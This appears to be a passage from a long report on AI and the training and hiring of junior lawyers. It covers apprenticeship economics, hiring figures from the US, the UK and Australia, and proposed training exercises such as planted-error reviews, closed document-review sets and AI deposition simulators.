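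The managers' own hiring expectations were less encouraging. Over the next two years, 31% expected AI to lead them to hire fewer entry-level employees and 5.5% expected to hire more. For experienced employees, 25% expected a decrease and 10% an increase. Most expected no change in either group. These answers don't support Rost and Stephany's prediction that AI would increase demand for experienced people. AI could still increase what experts can produce, since a company may need fewer of them when each one produces more. All the survey's answers are forecasts or hypothetical choices, and the sample covered manufacturing and the information economy, so they are only an indirect guide to law firms.

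### How well the models fit law firms

**Starting pay.** In Garicano and Rayo's original model, the associate earns nothing until her training ends. Real firms pay associates from the start, because associates have rent and student loans to pay and firms compete to hire them. The exchange still works if an associate brings in more than she earns, but a fixed salary makes the firm more vulnerable to AI than it is in the model. At $600 an hour and the average realization rate, an associate has to bill about 440 hours to cover a salary of $225,000, before overhead. If AI cut all her work to a fifth, as in the contract review example, and no new work replaced it, her 1,800 hours would fall to 360 and she would bring in $185,000, less than her salary.

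Becker's theory suggests that starting salaries should fall in that case, so that trainees keep paying for their training, but leading firms raised them in 2026. Slaw's *The Hidden Economics of the Vanishing Apprenticeship* (2026) reports that firms still sign up top law students two and a half years before they start work, sometimes for five-figure sums. This is some evidence that firms expect to keep making money from new associates. However, a firm that doubts it may still match its rivals' pay to avoid losing the best students, and a firm that recruits so far ahead has to guess what AI will be able to do by the time those students start.

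Firms write off some of a junior associate's hours, and clients refuse to pay for others. This fits the model, in which the partner teaches the associate a certain amount for free and recovers the cost later. A firm whose clients won't pay for beginners has to recover its money in the third, fourth and fifth years, when rivals most want to hire the associate.

In the model, no associate leaves before the end of training, because the partner always has just enough left to teach to make staying worthwhile. In practice, most associates leave before they could become partners. Some may have learned what they came for, and a few years at a large firm may be all the training that an in-house legal job requires. Others leave because they are tired or doubt that they will make partner. Since an associate in the model is always indifferent between staying and going, a small disappointment should be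 enough to make her leave. A firm that needs five years of work from her to break even would have to allow for that.

Some of what an associate learns is also worth less outside the firm. She knows its clients, its precedents and how its partners like to work, and she may not attract such large deals without its name. Garicano and Rayo's 2013 paper models this case. If a fully trained lawyer produces $1 million a year inside the firm but only $700,000 outside it, the firm can keep the other $300,000 every year after her training ends. That gives it an incentive to train people even if AI does all the junior work. The incentive is stronger for a firm with a famous name and loyal clients than for a small one, which may partly explain why the largest firms are less likely to give up training.

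In the models, a partner can teach as fast as he likes. If AI raises an associate's starting level from 37% to 50% of full output, the partner teaches her the extra 13 percentage points on the first day. But if judgment takes years of practice, she may need a year or two before her work is worth anything. Until then, she has no useful work to offer in exchange for training, and somebody has to supervise her. This is the most serious mismatch between the models and a law firm, and it suggests that training could become unprofitable at a higher ratio than the table shows.

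A senior lawyer can get through more work with AI, so the ceiling has probably risen. But if a firm bills by the hour and earns less from each matter, the ceiling could appear to fall in its accounts even as its lawyers become more productive. Whether training pays therefore depends on how firms charge as well as on what AI can do.

### Evidence that would place law above or below the threshold

According to Kellogg Insight, a company that wants to know its ratio has to compare what a highly trained person produces with AI's help to what AI produces alone. No published study seems to have done this for lawyers. A firm could have AI agents redo some past matters and experienced associates with the same tools redo others, then ask clients what they would pay for each result without telling them who produced it. Since a firm can't send out AI work that no lawyer has reviewed, the cost of the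 cheapest review the rules allow should be subtracted from the price of the AI version. Law would be safely above the threshold if an experienced associate with AI produced four times as much value in a year as AI alone, and well below it if the associate produced one and a half times as much.

Existing benchmarks can't be used to calculate this ratio because they don't measure how much mistakes reduce the value of the work. Even the best model in the Harvey tests missed something on most tasks. If a client would pay almost the full price for work with one or two gaps, AI alone is already close to the ceiling. If the work is worth little until an experienced lawyer has found the gaps, the ratio is high.

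The answer probably also differs by kind of work. For a first reading of standard contracts, an experienced lawyer may add so little to AI's work that the ratio is close to 1. It should be much higher for negotiating a purchase agreement or cross-examining a witness, which AI can't do alone. Associates train for a whole career, so work that AI can't do alone counts for more. Large firms with varied work are therefore probably above the threshold for now, but a practice that does mainly routine review could easily be below it.

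Firms' own records could show whether AI is shortening training. The model predicts that, below the threshold, training gets shorter before it disappears. Associates in the practice groups that use AI most would start on harder work, run matters alone and reach senior rates earlier than associates in other groups. Above the threshold, the length of training wouldn't change. Faster promotion alone wouldn't be enough evidence, since AI might also help people learn faster, but combined with falling profit per new associate it would be a warning. A drop in starting salaries relative to those of fourth-years would be another warning, because it would mean that beginners had less routine work to exchange for training.

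The number of new lawyers a firm hires is a poorer guide. A firm above the threshold may hire fewer because business is slow, and one below it may keep hiring because its rivals do. Hiring totals also would not show the harm Ide describes, in which just as many beginners find jobs but fewer of them learn from the best lawyers. To detect that, researchers would have to record which partners each new associate works with and compare the results with records from before AI.

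## What has happened to entry-level legal hiring

The largest American law firms hired 7.5% fewer graduates from the class of 2025 than from the class before it, their first cut since the class of 2014. Firms had chosen most of these graduates in 2023, when few lawyers used language models on client matters, though AI was spreading through the profession by the time the graduates started work. The number of legal jobs in the United States has since reached a record. Firms that cited AI as a reason for cutting jobs have mostly cut support staff.

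### The class of 2025

Gray and Taylor found that 92.8% of the class of 2025 had jobs in March 2026, ten months after graduation, the second-highest rate on record after the previous year's 93.4%. A record 84.6% had jobs that require or anticipate admission to the bar. The number of jobs fell by 7.7%, to 32,619, but the class was 7.0% smaller, so the employment rate hardly changed.

The lost jobs, some of them calculated from NALP's percentages, were spread across every kind of employer:

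| Employer | Fewer jobs than for the class of 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Law firms with more than 500 lawyers | about 540 | −7.5% |
| All other law firms | about 400 | −3% |
| Government, except clerkships | about 670 | −14.6% |
| Public interest organizations | more than 475 | −13.9% |
| Business | about 295 | −11.9% |
| Judicial clerkships | about 295 | −8.3% |
| Education | 39 | −8.1% |

About two in five of the lost jobs were in government and public interest work, where the main causes were unrelated to AI. The Trump administration froze federal hiring in January 2025, and agencies withdrew offers that students had already accepted. Funding cuts then forced many nonprofits to hire fewer people or close.

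The largest firms, those with more than 500 lawyers, account for only a fifth of the loss. They hired 6,588 graduates, 7.5% fewer than the year before but two-thirds more than the roughly 3,950 they hired from the class of 2014. The true fall from the year before may have been somewhat larger, because a merger can push a firm over 500 lawyers and add its graduates to this group. The largest firms' share of the class barely changed, from about 18.3% to 18.2%, so their hiring shrank almost in line with the number of graduates. But these firms turn away many applicants, so a smaller class need not have reduced their hiring.

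Hiring by firms of ten lawyers or fewer fell by only about 80 graduates, or less than 2%. Small firms usually hire close to the start date, so they could have reacted to the AI tools of 2025 sooner than large firms. They don't seem to have done so, although many never had much document review to automate.

### Smaller summer programs

Large firms mostly set the size of their first-year classes when they choose their summer associates. According to NALP's *Law Student Recruiting Moves Earlier as Employer-Sponsored Hiring Expands, New Report Finds* (2026), 97% of the second-year law students in the 2025 summer programs got an offer to return as associates, and 89% of those accepted. The average program had ten second-year students per office in 2022 and 2023, nine in 2024 and eight in 2025. James Leipold, a former head of NALP, writes in *NALP: Accelerating Recruiting Trends Amidst Market Slowdown*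 that the largest firms' summer classes in 2025 were their smallest since 2012.

The students get their offers long before they start work. The table combines NALP's figures with those in ABA Journal:

| Graduating class | When firms made most summer offers | Median offers per office | Average summer class per office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2023 | 7 | 9 (summer 2024) |
| 2026 | 2024 | 6 | 8 (summer 2025) |
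| 2027 | April to June 2025 | 4 | not yet published (summer 2026) |

The median of four offers per office is the lowest NALP has recorded, but it makes the decline look worse than it was. The total number of offers for summer 2026 rose by 0.4%. The median can fall while the total rises if many small offices make fewer offers and a few big ones make more. Students also accepted 52% of the offers, up from 49%. If the two years' figures cover similar offices, about 6% more students accepted a place for summer 2026 than for summer 2025, and the programs may have stopped shrinking.

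A smaller summer program doesn't always lead to a smaller first-year class. Bloomberg Government's *Cooley Dials Down Recruiting Pressure Cooker for Summer Program* (2026) reports that Cooley, a Silicon Valley firm, expects its 2027 summer program to be 30% to 40% smaller than its 2026 program. The firm still plans to hire at least as many first-year associates in 2028 as in earlier years. It will fill the remaining places later, once it has a better idea of how many people it needs, partly by hiring final-year law students.

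### More experienced hires

Firms are also hiring more of their associates from other firms. In 2025, these lateral hires made up 49% of newly hired associates, while 38% came straight from law school, down from 46% in the two previous years. The figures come from Firm Prospects, which tracks 4,000 firms, and were reported in ABA Journal's *Firms are pivoting toward associates with more experience, new report says*.

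Firm Prospects also found that total associate hiring fell by about 5%. These figures imply that for every 100 associates firms hired in 2024, they hired about 95 in 2025, and the number of new graduates among them fell from 46 to about 36. That decline of more than a fifth is three times the one NALP found at the largest firms.

A third count, from the data company SurePoint, shows graduate hiring roughly flat at the 200 American firms with the highest revenue. They hired 7,489 graduates in 2022, 7,640 in 2023, 7,417 in 2024 and 7,426 in 2025 (Artificial Lawyer, *New Associate Hiring is Flat*, 2026). The three counts cover different sets of firms and may define a new graduate differently, for example in how they treat someone who first works for a judge for a year. SurePoint and Firm Prospects agree that firms hired more laterals than graduates in 2025, so the shift toward experience is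 better established than the size of the fall in graduate hiring.

In a survey of large firms by Citigroup and Hildebrandt Consulting, 86% planned to employ more associates by 2027, but only 35% planned larger first-year classes, according to Law360 Pulse's *Law Firms' Junior Roles At Risk From AI, Report Says* (2025). Many of the other 65% may plan to hire as many graduates as before. Citigroup and Hildebrandt interpret the gap between the two answers to mean that associates will be more senior on average, and they think generative AI is the likely reason. Hildebrandt's founder, Brad Hildebrandt, told Bloomberg Government that he did not expect AI to lead to layoffs of associates.

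These plans can't all succeed through lateral hiring alone. When a firm hires an associate from a rival, the total number of trained associates stays the same. If 86% of large firms want more trained associates and few want to train more beginners, they will have to take lawyers from smaller firms and government, or persuade their own associates to stay longer.

### Record employment, with gaps in the figures

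Total legal employment has grown. Law360's *US Legal Sector Jobs Reached Record High In October* reports that the sector added 2,400 jobs in October 2026. In May, the sector employed 1,237,200 people, 7.6% more than five years earlier, according to a Reuters article quoted by TaxProf Blog (2026). *Legal Jobs by the Numbers So Far in 2026* (Mehta, 2026) reports a gain of about 20,800 jobs in the year to April.

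The May figure is too broad to support Reuters's reading of it as a sign that AI tools had not yet affected staffing, because it combines lawyers, paralegals and legal assistants of every age. A drop of 540 in the number of graduates hired by the largest firms would not be noticeable in a sector that adds more than 20,000 jobs a year, and firms could replace many more beginners with experienced lawyers without changing the total.

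The same total doesn't show what is happening to paralegals, and it may leave out many contract lawyers. It counts jobs by the employer's industry, so a lawyer on a staffing agency's payroll may not be counted as a legal worker. There seems to be no separate published count of contract lawyers. If agencies now hire fewer of them, the employment figures would barely show it. This is a serious gap because contract lawyers do the work that AI has most clearly reduced, as the Redgrave case study showed.

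Individual firms differ on whether to employ fewer paralegals or more. Freshfields cut around 20 paralegal jobs at its Manchester center in 2025 and has planned no more cuts there, according to Legal Business' *Freshfields concludes redundancies in Manchester, with around 20 paralegals axed*. The firm told the Law Gazette that it was investing in technology and adapting to a changing market, but did not mention AI. Another British firm, Irwin Mitchell, decided to abolish the job of litigation assistant. This affected 58 people, most of whom the firm expected to move into other jobs. The Law Gazette understood that AI had played a part in the decision. But Irwin Mitchell gave some of the assistants' billable work to paralegals and said it planned to employ more paralegals.

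### Trainees in Britain and Australia

Large firms in England and Wales hire most of their trainees on training contracts. Legal Cheek, a news site for law students and young lawyers, has followed 67 leading firms in the City of London since 2019. These firms offered 1,961 training contracts in the 2019 recruiting cycle, 2,267 at the peak in 2024 and 2,093 in the 2026 cycle. The last figure is nearly 8% below the peak but 7% above 2019.

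Legal Cheek's September 2026 count shows a further fall of 1.7%. But some American firms in London are quickly adding training contracts. Gibson Dunn has gone from 15 to 25, and Milbank from eight to 15. These firms can buy the same AI tools as their British competitors, so access to AI doesn't by itself lead a firm to hire fewer beginners. Scottish Legal News' *Trainee solicitor record broken again as growth continues* reports that Scotland, which has its own legal system, had a record of nearly 800 new trainees in the latest year it covers. A third of them were at firms with five partners or fewer.

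Job advertisements suggest a much sharper decline. The Business Times' *AI turns coders, lawyers and analysts into ghosts of London's past* (2026) reports that postings for corporate lawyers in the City have dropped from the hundreds to double digits. But firms generally recruit trainees through annual application rounds, so these postings probably reflect demand for qualified lawyers more than for trainees. Postings for management consultants and digital marketing managers fell just as far, which would also fit a weak economy.

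Australia has the clearest case of a firm hiring fewer beginners because of AI. MinterEllison cut its graduate intake by 31%, from 104 to 72, and publicly linked the decision to AI (Robbie 2026, Lawyers Weekly). Rachel Banks, who is in charge of personnel, said AI now handles much of the routine work graduates used to do, according to LawFuel's *MinterEllison Slashing Graduate Jobs*. Graduate hiring across eight leading Australian firms fell by about 7%. The other firms blamed the economy or changes in the kinds of work they do.

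### Firms that named AI when cutting jobs

Clifford Chance, one of the largest British law firms, told its London support staff in October 2025 that it would cut about 50 jobs and change another 35. Legal Business' *Clifford Chance to cut 10% of London business support staff* reports that about 550 jobs were under review, in departments such as finance, human resources and IT. The firm reportedly told staff that AI and lower demand for some services had contributed. It also cited the growing amount of work done in Poland and India, according to Legal Cheek's *AI reportedly to blame* (2025). Its public statement mentioned only new roles, changed teams and some reductions, and the firm declined to comment on AI.

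Baker McKenzie was more open, saying in February 2026 that it had reviewed its support functions to rethink how it works, "including through our use of AI". Legal Cheek printed the statement in *Baker McKenzie to cut business services roles as AI use grows* (2026). RollOnFriday, a legal news site, estimated the cuts at 600 to 1,000 jobs, or less than 10% of support staff worldwide, in marketing, secretarial work, research and know-how. Of these, research and know-how are the closest to what junior lawyers do.

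Recruiters and consultants doubted that AI was the main reason. ABA Journal's *Could BigLaw blame AI for staffing cuts* quotes Cat Casey, who works for a technology conference company, calling AI "a very convenient boogeyman to blame". In 2024, 62.1% of the more than 12,000 people at Baker McKenzie were not lawyers, compared with an average of 48.5% at the 100 largest American firms. A firm with so many support staff had a reason to cut some even without AI. The upper estimate of 1,000 jobs is also probably too high, since a tenth of the support staff would be about 750 people.

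Other firms have made similar cuts and explained them differently. K&L Gates cut about 10% of its support staff in July 2026 after what its global managing partner called a review of the firm's structure (Winter, 2026, *K&L Gates to axe 10% of support staff*). In October, CMS began cutting support jobs in the UK and said clients wanted faster advice that uses technology (Peacock, 2026, *CMS plans cuts to business services team across UK offices*).

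A firm's stated reason is weak evidence whether or not it blames AI. A firm may blame AI to make ordinary cost-cutting sound modern, while a firm that is replacing people with AI may keep quiet to avoid alarming the students it wants to recruit. MinterEllison's explanation is more convincing than most because the firm named specific work that graduates no longer do, but it has not published how many hours AI saved.

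### Whether AI caused the fall

AI can't have replaced much junior legal work before firms decided how many of the class of 2025 to hire. Firms made most of their summer offers to this class in 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4. Even Paul Weiss, an early adopter, only began testing Harvey's tools that year, according to Axios. In a March 2024 press release, listed in its *Perspectives on Law Student Recruiting* (2025), NALP described the 2023 recruiting cycle as the softest since the Great Recession.

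A correction in hiring after the pandemic explains that timing better. Firms hired heavily in 2021 and 2022, and when demand slowed they had too many lawyers. In 2022, Cooley laid off 78 lawyers in its US offices and offered new corporate associates $100,000 to start a year late. A firm that has just paid graduates to delay their start has reason to make fewer offers the following summer.

Firms might also have cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do later. In *The Job Market for New Law Grads*, Leipold blames uncertainty about AI for the fall in hiring at large firms. But the Citigroup survey is a good reason to doubt this explanation for the classes of 2025 and 2026. In late 2024, 91% of firms surveyed did not expect AI to change their leverage by 2026. A few may have held back some places as a precaution, but most were not planning for smaller junior ranks when they recruited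 those classes.

The correction is a less convincing explanation for the years since, when large firms' revenue has grown quickly. Artificial Lawyer argues that firms growing this fast would normally need more beginners, and considers it reasonable to suspect that AI now plays some part. It also lists causes that don't depend on AI: clients resist paying for inexperienced lawyers, lateral hires bring in more per hour and need less training, and companies keep more routine work in-house. But these pressures are old, and the largest firms still hired 80% more graduates from the class of 2024 than from the class of 2014. The pressures can explain why firms prefer lateral hires, but they less easily explain why that preference became stronger in 2025.

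Expectations about AI have also changed. By late 2025, a quarter of firms in the Citigroup survey expected AI to change their leverage by 2027. These expectations could have affected the offers firms made in 2026, mostly to students who will graduate in 2028.

Gray, NALP's executive director, leaves open whether the fall is a temporary correction or the start of a structural change driven partly by generative AI. She sees a possible sign of structural change in business employers' share of graduate jobs, which is the lowest in 35 years. But business had already slipped from its usual second place among employers by the class of 2019, before language models could do much legal work. On the present evidence, the correction and the preference for experienced lawyers are enough to explain the fall for the class of 2025. AI could be holding down hiring for later classes, but we can't yet tell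 from the figures.

### What the next classes could show

The class of 2026 will probably not settle the question. Its summer programs were smaller, so the number of first-years at large firms should fall again whatever the cause. Firms chose the class of 2027 when AI tools were more common, and most of the class of 2028 after many firms had begun to expect changes in staffing. Those two classes offer a better test:

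| Evidence | If firms were correcting earlier overhiring | If AI is reducing the need for beginners |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates hired by large firms | The number levels off, then rises with demand | The number stays flat or falls while demand and lateral hiring grow |
| Firms that cut the most | Those that hired the most in 2021 and 2022 | Those that use AI the most, even if they hired cautiously then |
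| Practice groups that cut the most | Those short of work | Those that did the most document and contract review, even if they are busy |
| First-years' hours on similar matters | Little change | A clear fall |

If firms preferred lateral hires for reasons unrelated to AI, that could also produce the first pattern in the right-hand column, so the practice groups and the hours are more useful evidence. If clients object to paying for beginners, firms would probably cut beginners in every group with such clients, including groups where AI does little of the work.

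Employment rates will be a poor guide to AI's effect on hiring because the coming classes are much larger. Leipold notes that the class of 2028 was the largest to enter law school in 13 years. If it is 10% larger than the previous class and firms hire the same number of people, a smaller share will find jobs even if AI has no effect. Researchers should compare the number of graduates hired, counting first-year associates as well as summer associates. Otherwise, a firm that follows Cooley's plan would appear to cut its intake by a third when it was only hiring later.

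## Exercises that could replace the lost practice

Each new associate will do less of the reading and drafting that trained earlier ones. Firms can assign some of that work as exercises instead. An exercise can be much shorter than the task it replaces, because no client needs the result and a supervisor can choose the most instructive documents.

The table lists five kinds of exercise. The times are rough estimates, since firms don't seem to have published their own.

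| Exercise | Lost lesson it targets | Senior lawyer's time |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt without AI, then comparison with the tool's version | Getting from a question to an answer, as in a research memo | 30 to 60 minutes per memo |
| AI output with planted errors | Close reading of testimony and contracts | Two or three hours to prepare, then very little |
| Closed cases with known answers | Judging what is responsive or privileged, and what a normal clause looks like | A few hours to settle the answers, then an hour per group |
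| Simulated depositions and negotiations | How witnesses hedge and evade, and how the other side bargains | Up to 30 minutes to discuss each session |
| Attending real meetings, depositions and hearings | How one task fits into the whole matter | 30 minutes per event |

### Trying the task before seeing the AI version

As the comparison with surgery suggested, an associate can write a memo without AI and then compare it with an AI tool's version. She lists the differences and decides which version is better on each point. A partner then explains the differences to her, because she may not be able to tell which version is right.

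The best evidence on the order of these steps comes from outside law. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) reports an experiment in which 393 people read conflicting documents about chemical contamination in a town and wrote an essay justifying a decision. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes and could use a GPT-4o chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

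| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Memory of the documents, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

People in a hurry did better with AI from the start, while those with enough time tended to do better if they began alone. The overall reversal is unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences between individual groups' essays at 30 minutes could be. With 30 minutes, people who used the chatbot at the end made about as many arguments as those who never had it, and their essays were less one-sided. A partner would want the same result from an associate who compares her own memo with the tool's.

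The experiment measured participants' essays and what they remembered immediately afterwards, so it can't show whether they would write a better essay alone next time. Two other studies come closer to measuring learning. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026) tested software that decided when learners could use AI. Learners using the software learned more than people with unrestricted access, but only "potentially" more than people with no access. *Impact of Guidance and Interaction Strategies for LLM Use on Learner Performance* (Kumar and colleagues, 2023) found that students encouraged to solve problems first and consult AI afterwards did about as well in the final exam as students given other guidance. The paper also cites a larger controlled study in which GPT-4's explanations helped learners more if they had already tried the problem.

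The evidence favors trying first over using AI from the start. There is weaker evidence that comparing the attempt with the AI's output adds much to what the attempt alone teaches. The exercise suits client work only when the deadline is generous.

Students at the University of Law in England often spend an hour drafting a clause and then see what a chatbot produces. Patrick Grant, who teaches legal technology there, told the Law Gazette that nearly all of them agree the AI's version would do as a first draft but nothing more. His account doesn't show whether the exercise improved the students' own drafting.

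The method also depends on trainees being honest about what they wrote and what AI wrote. *Prompt, review, repeat*, a guide for trainees by Batallas and Helps, describes a junior who hands in a polished research note without mentioning that AI wrote the first draft. A supervisor who marks up that note is correcting the AI's reasoning and learns nothing about how the trainee reasons.

### Finding planted errors

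Juniors increasingly check AI output, but Martin warns in *When AI forces us to rethink how we train junior lawyers* that firms don't teach them how to do it systematically. Law360's *7 AI Training Tips for Law Firm Summer Associate Programs* suggests building training around real junior tasks and asking students how they would verify the result. Planting errors in the AI output lets trainers score how well students verify it.

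Suppose a senior associate takes an accurate AI summary of the refrigeration engineer's deposition and introduces errors into ten of its 60 statements. A reader can catch four of the errors, such as a dropped "I think", by checking the cited lines. For the other six, the cited lines support the altered statement, but a later passage contradicts it. A junior has two hours to check the summary against the transcript. She flags 12 statements, seven of which contain errors, so she has found 70% of the errors and 58% of her flags are correct.

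A junior learns more from her score on each type of error than from her total. If she found all four errors of the first type but only three of the second, she has been opening the citations but not looking for later corrections. The exercise includes the 50 accurate statements to penalize a junior who flags everything.

One objection is that checking legal work requires the judgment the exercise is supposed to teach. Roberts and Wilkins describe good work with AI as the product of four factors, of which knowledge of the field is the limiting one. If they are right, a junior who knows very little about contracts will gain little from being good with the tool.

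Research on teaching people about AI's mistakes partly supports such exercises. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) examined training that describes the kinds of question on which a model tends to fail. The training appeared to help people recognize when not to use the model, but it did not appear to make their work with AI more accurate. Some people who knew they should not rely on the model could not do the task themselves.

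The objection is weakest for the four errors in the cited lines, which a careful beginner can catch by reading those lines. It is much stronger for a memo that omits an important issue. Firms can reduce the problem by having juniors do each kind of task unaided before they check AI versions of it. They should also collect mistakes their tools have made, since invented errors may be easier to spot.

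### Closed cases with known answers

A junior lawyer can work through a closed case and immediately check her decisions against those the senior lawyers made. Breast cancer screening has used this kind of practice for years, with biopsies and follow-up scans showing which answers are right.

In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* (Trieu, Lewis and colleagues, 2021), 25 Vietnamese radiologists read 60 mammograms, 22 of which showed cancer. Most of the cancers were star-shaped tumors, which radiologists in Vietnam often missed. A system then showed each reader their mistakes, and they read another 60 cases. Readers with less than two years' experience found 38% of the star-shaped tumors in the first set and 53% in the second. More experienced readers went from 65% to 69%, which could be chance.

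The readers also raised more false alarms, with the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared falling by 18.5%. One measure of overall accuracy rose by 11%, while another fell by 5%. The study had no control group, so it can't distinguish better detection of tumors from a greater readiness to suspect them. About a third of the cases showed cancer, compared with fewer than 1% in ordinary screening, and people who see many cancers may come to expect them.

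A better choice of cases may correct this. Readers in the UK's screening program must take part in a testing scheme that uses sets of 60 cases. *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023) reports that the scheme offered an optional set in 2021 to reduce false alarms. Among 317 readers who took the tests before and after it, the share of cases they would have called back for further examination fell significantly. This suggests that document review exercises should include many documents that look responsive but aren't.

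Australia's breast screening program also requires new radiologists to do 2,000 "shadow reads" before they can report on mammograms alone, according to *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists*. After that, they receive biopsy results every month and a personal report every three months showing how many cancers they found and missed. A junior associate would make as many decisions in ten exercises of 200 documents each.

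Law, however, has no equivalent of a biopsy to confirm the right answer. Two competent lawyers often disagree about which documents are responsive, as the overlap figures for professional reviewers showed, so the "known" answer is one lawyer's opinion. The exercise has to allow for the junior being right.

### An illustration with 200 documents

The figures in this example are invented. The supermarket's lawsuit has ended, and the refrigeration manufacturer has allowed its law firm to use old documents for training. (A firm without such permission could use a public collection, such as the Enron emails.)

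1. A senior associate chooses 200 documents. If 7% of the collection is responsive, a random sample would contain only about 14 responsive documents, so she adds more, along with some near misses.
2. A partner codes all 200 without seeing the tool's labels and gives a short reason for each difficult decision. At 60 documents an hour, this takes about three hours and 20 minutes, but the firm has to do it only once.
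3. The junior associate reads the complaint, the document request and the review protocol. She then codes the documents without AI in about five hours, noting her reasons whenever she is unsure.
4. The firm's tool codes the same documents from the same protocol.
5. The junior compares the three sets of decisions.

| Partner | Junior | Tool | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | Responsive | Responsive | 36 |
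| Responsive | Not responsive | Responsive | 15 |
| Responsive | Responsive | Not responsive | 4 |
| Responsive | Not responsive | Not responsive | 5 |
| Not responsive | Responsive | Responsive | 9 |
| Not responsive | Responsive | Not responsive | 6 |
| Not responsive | Not responsive | Responsive | 10 |
| Not responsive | Not responsive | Not responsive | 115 |

The partner marked 60 documents responsive. Measured against the partner's decisions, the results are:

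| | Junior | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 55 | 70 |
| Of these, responsive according to the partner | 40 | 51 |
| Recall | 67% | 85% |
| Precision | 73% | 73% |
| Overlap with the partner | 53% | 65% |
| Same decision as the partner | 82.5% | 86% |
| Kappa | 0.57 | 0.68 |

The 82.5% makes the junior look better than she was, because someone who marked nothing responsive would have agreed with the partner on 70% of the documents. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

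- Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the junior had chosen her 55 documents at random, she and the partner would still have agreed on about 59% of the 200. Her kappa is therefore (0.825 − 0.59) ÷ (1 − 0.59), or 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

These scores show how much her coding differed from the partner's, but not why. To find the reasons, she and the partner spend an hour on the 49 documents that the three did not all code the same way.

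They start with the 15 documents that the partner and the tool marked responsive and the junior rejected. Eleven are test reports on an older compressor that used the same valve. The junior had thought the request covered only the new model. That misunderstanding caused her to miss more than half of the 20 responsive documents she missed in total, and without it her recall would have been 85%, the same as the tool's. The contract lawyers in the Redgrave case study may have misread their test in a similar way.

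The partner next reviews the nine documents that both the junior and the tool marked responsive but the partner did not. The partner reads the junior's reasons before the tool's and changes two decisions. A second senior lawyer should confirm such changes, because a well-written explanation can persuade people even when it is wrong. The corrected answers then go into the set for the next junior.

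The tool marked 14 documents differently from both lawyers, and these show her where it is unreliable. It missed four emails about "the March problem" that never mention a valve, and it marked ten documents responsive only because they contained the word "crack".

The junior missed the five documents that the partner marked responsive because recognizing them required facts outside the file, such as an engineer's nickname for a supplier. She could not have learned these facts by reading more carefully, so the lesson for her is to ask more questions before she starts.

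A few weeks later, she codes a new set without help. With only 60 responsive documents in each set, a rise in recall from 67% to 75% could easily be luck, while a rise to 85% probably would not be.

If 20 juniors do the first set and discuss it in groups of five, the partner spends about seven hours and 20 minutes in total, or 22 minutes per junior. Each junior spends about six hours and gets an explanation for most of her mistakes, which many associates who reviewed thousands of documents never got.

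### Practicing on an AI witness

Few juniors ever got to question a witness, so a simulated deposition could teach them more than the summaries it replaces. LawSites' *AltaClaro and Verbit Launch DepoSim, an AI-Powered Deposition Simulator for Litigators* (2026) describes a simulator from a legal training company and a transcription company. The user uploads an outline and chooses one of five witness personalities, such as the Overtalker or the Polished Professional, and one of five kinds of opposing lawyer. The user then asks questions aloud, the AI witness answers, and the AI lawyer objects.

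Within minutes of the session ending, the software produces a report on skills such as handling exhibits, wording questions and following up on answers. In a demonstration, it cited the point in the transcript where the user had asked two questions at once, explained why this was a problem and suggested an alternative. The user can pass the report and transcript to a supervising partner.

Six large US firms tried DepoSim for five weeks and logged more than 160 hours. According to the companies, 97% of participants strongly agreed that it was valuable for training. Taft (2026) has since introduced it across its commercial litigation group. Littler (2026), an employment law firm, has adopted it firmwide, using a fictional employment case written for the purpose and no client data. Pulse 2.0's *Vanderbilt Law School Partners With AltaClaro To Bring AI-Powered DepoSim Deposition Simulator* reports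 that Vanderbilt became the first law school to use it, in fall 2026. None of these announcements reports whether users got better at taking depositions.

A trial with novice counselors is a good reason to want that evidence. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2026) recruited 94 people with little or no counseling experience. Each had a ten-minute text conversation with an AI patient, practiced for 20 minutes with a second, and then talked by text with a third for ten minutes. During the practice, a randomly chosen half could read AI feedback on each reply, with suggestions for a better one. Software then classified the participants' messages.

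| Change in share of replies | Practice only | Practice with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Strong use of empathy | −9.6 points | +5.4 points |
| Good reflection of what the patient said | +1.4 | +3.7 |
| Good questions | +2.4 | +6.6 |
| Inappropriate suggestions | −5.9 | −5.5 |

The two groups differed significantly only in empathy. The difference was substantial, at 0.72 standard deviations, but more of it came from empathy falling in the group that practiced without feedback than from it rising in the group that received feedback. The feedback group also improved significantly in reflections and questions, but not clearly more than the other group.

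Louie and colleagues offer a convincing explanation for the decline. The AI patients resisted unwanted advice, and both groups gave less of it. But the patients reacted much the same whether or not a reply was empathetic, so people without feedback had no reason to keep trying to be empathetic. If an AI witness answers good and bad questions equally fully, a junior lawyer could pick up bad habits in the same way.

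Participants could not easily tell this was happening. In the practice-only group, confidence in listening and questioning skills rose while empathy fell. At least 88 of the 94 participants rated each AI patient as authentic. The high satisfaction scores from the DepoSim pilot are therefore weak evidence of whether anyone improved.

The study had no group that trained without AI, so it can't show whether AI practice is better than a lecture or a role-play with a colleague. It also lasted only 75 minutes, and the final test used another AI patient instead of a person. The software that judged the replies was only moderately accurate. The researchers cite analyses of many earlier studies in which practice with actors and human role-play improved medical and nursing students' skills. It is less certain whether AI can replace the actors. *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients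 in Online Counselling Training* (2026) notes that earlier work had never measured how differently AI and human clients behave in training.

Research on legal simulators has mostly tested the quality of the simulators. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) introduced a system that generates the next question a particular US Supreme Court justice might ask in oral argument. The paper evaluated the questions for realism and usefulness in teaching. No published trial seems to have tested whether practice with such a system makes lawyers better advocates.

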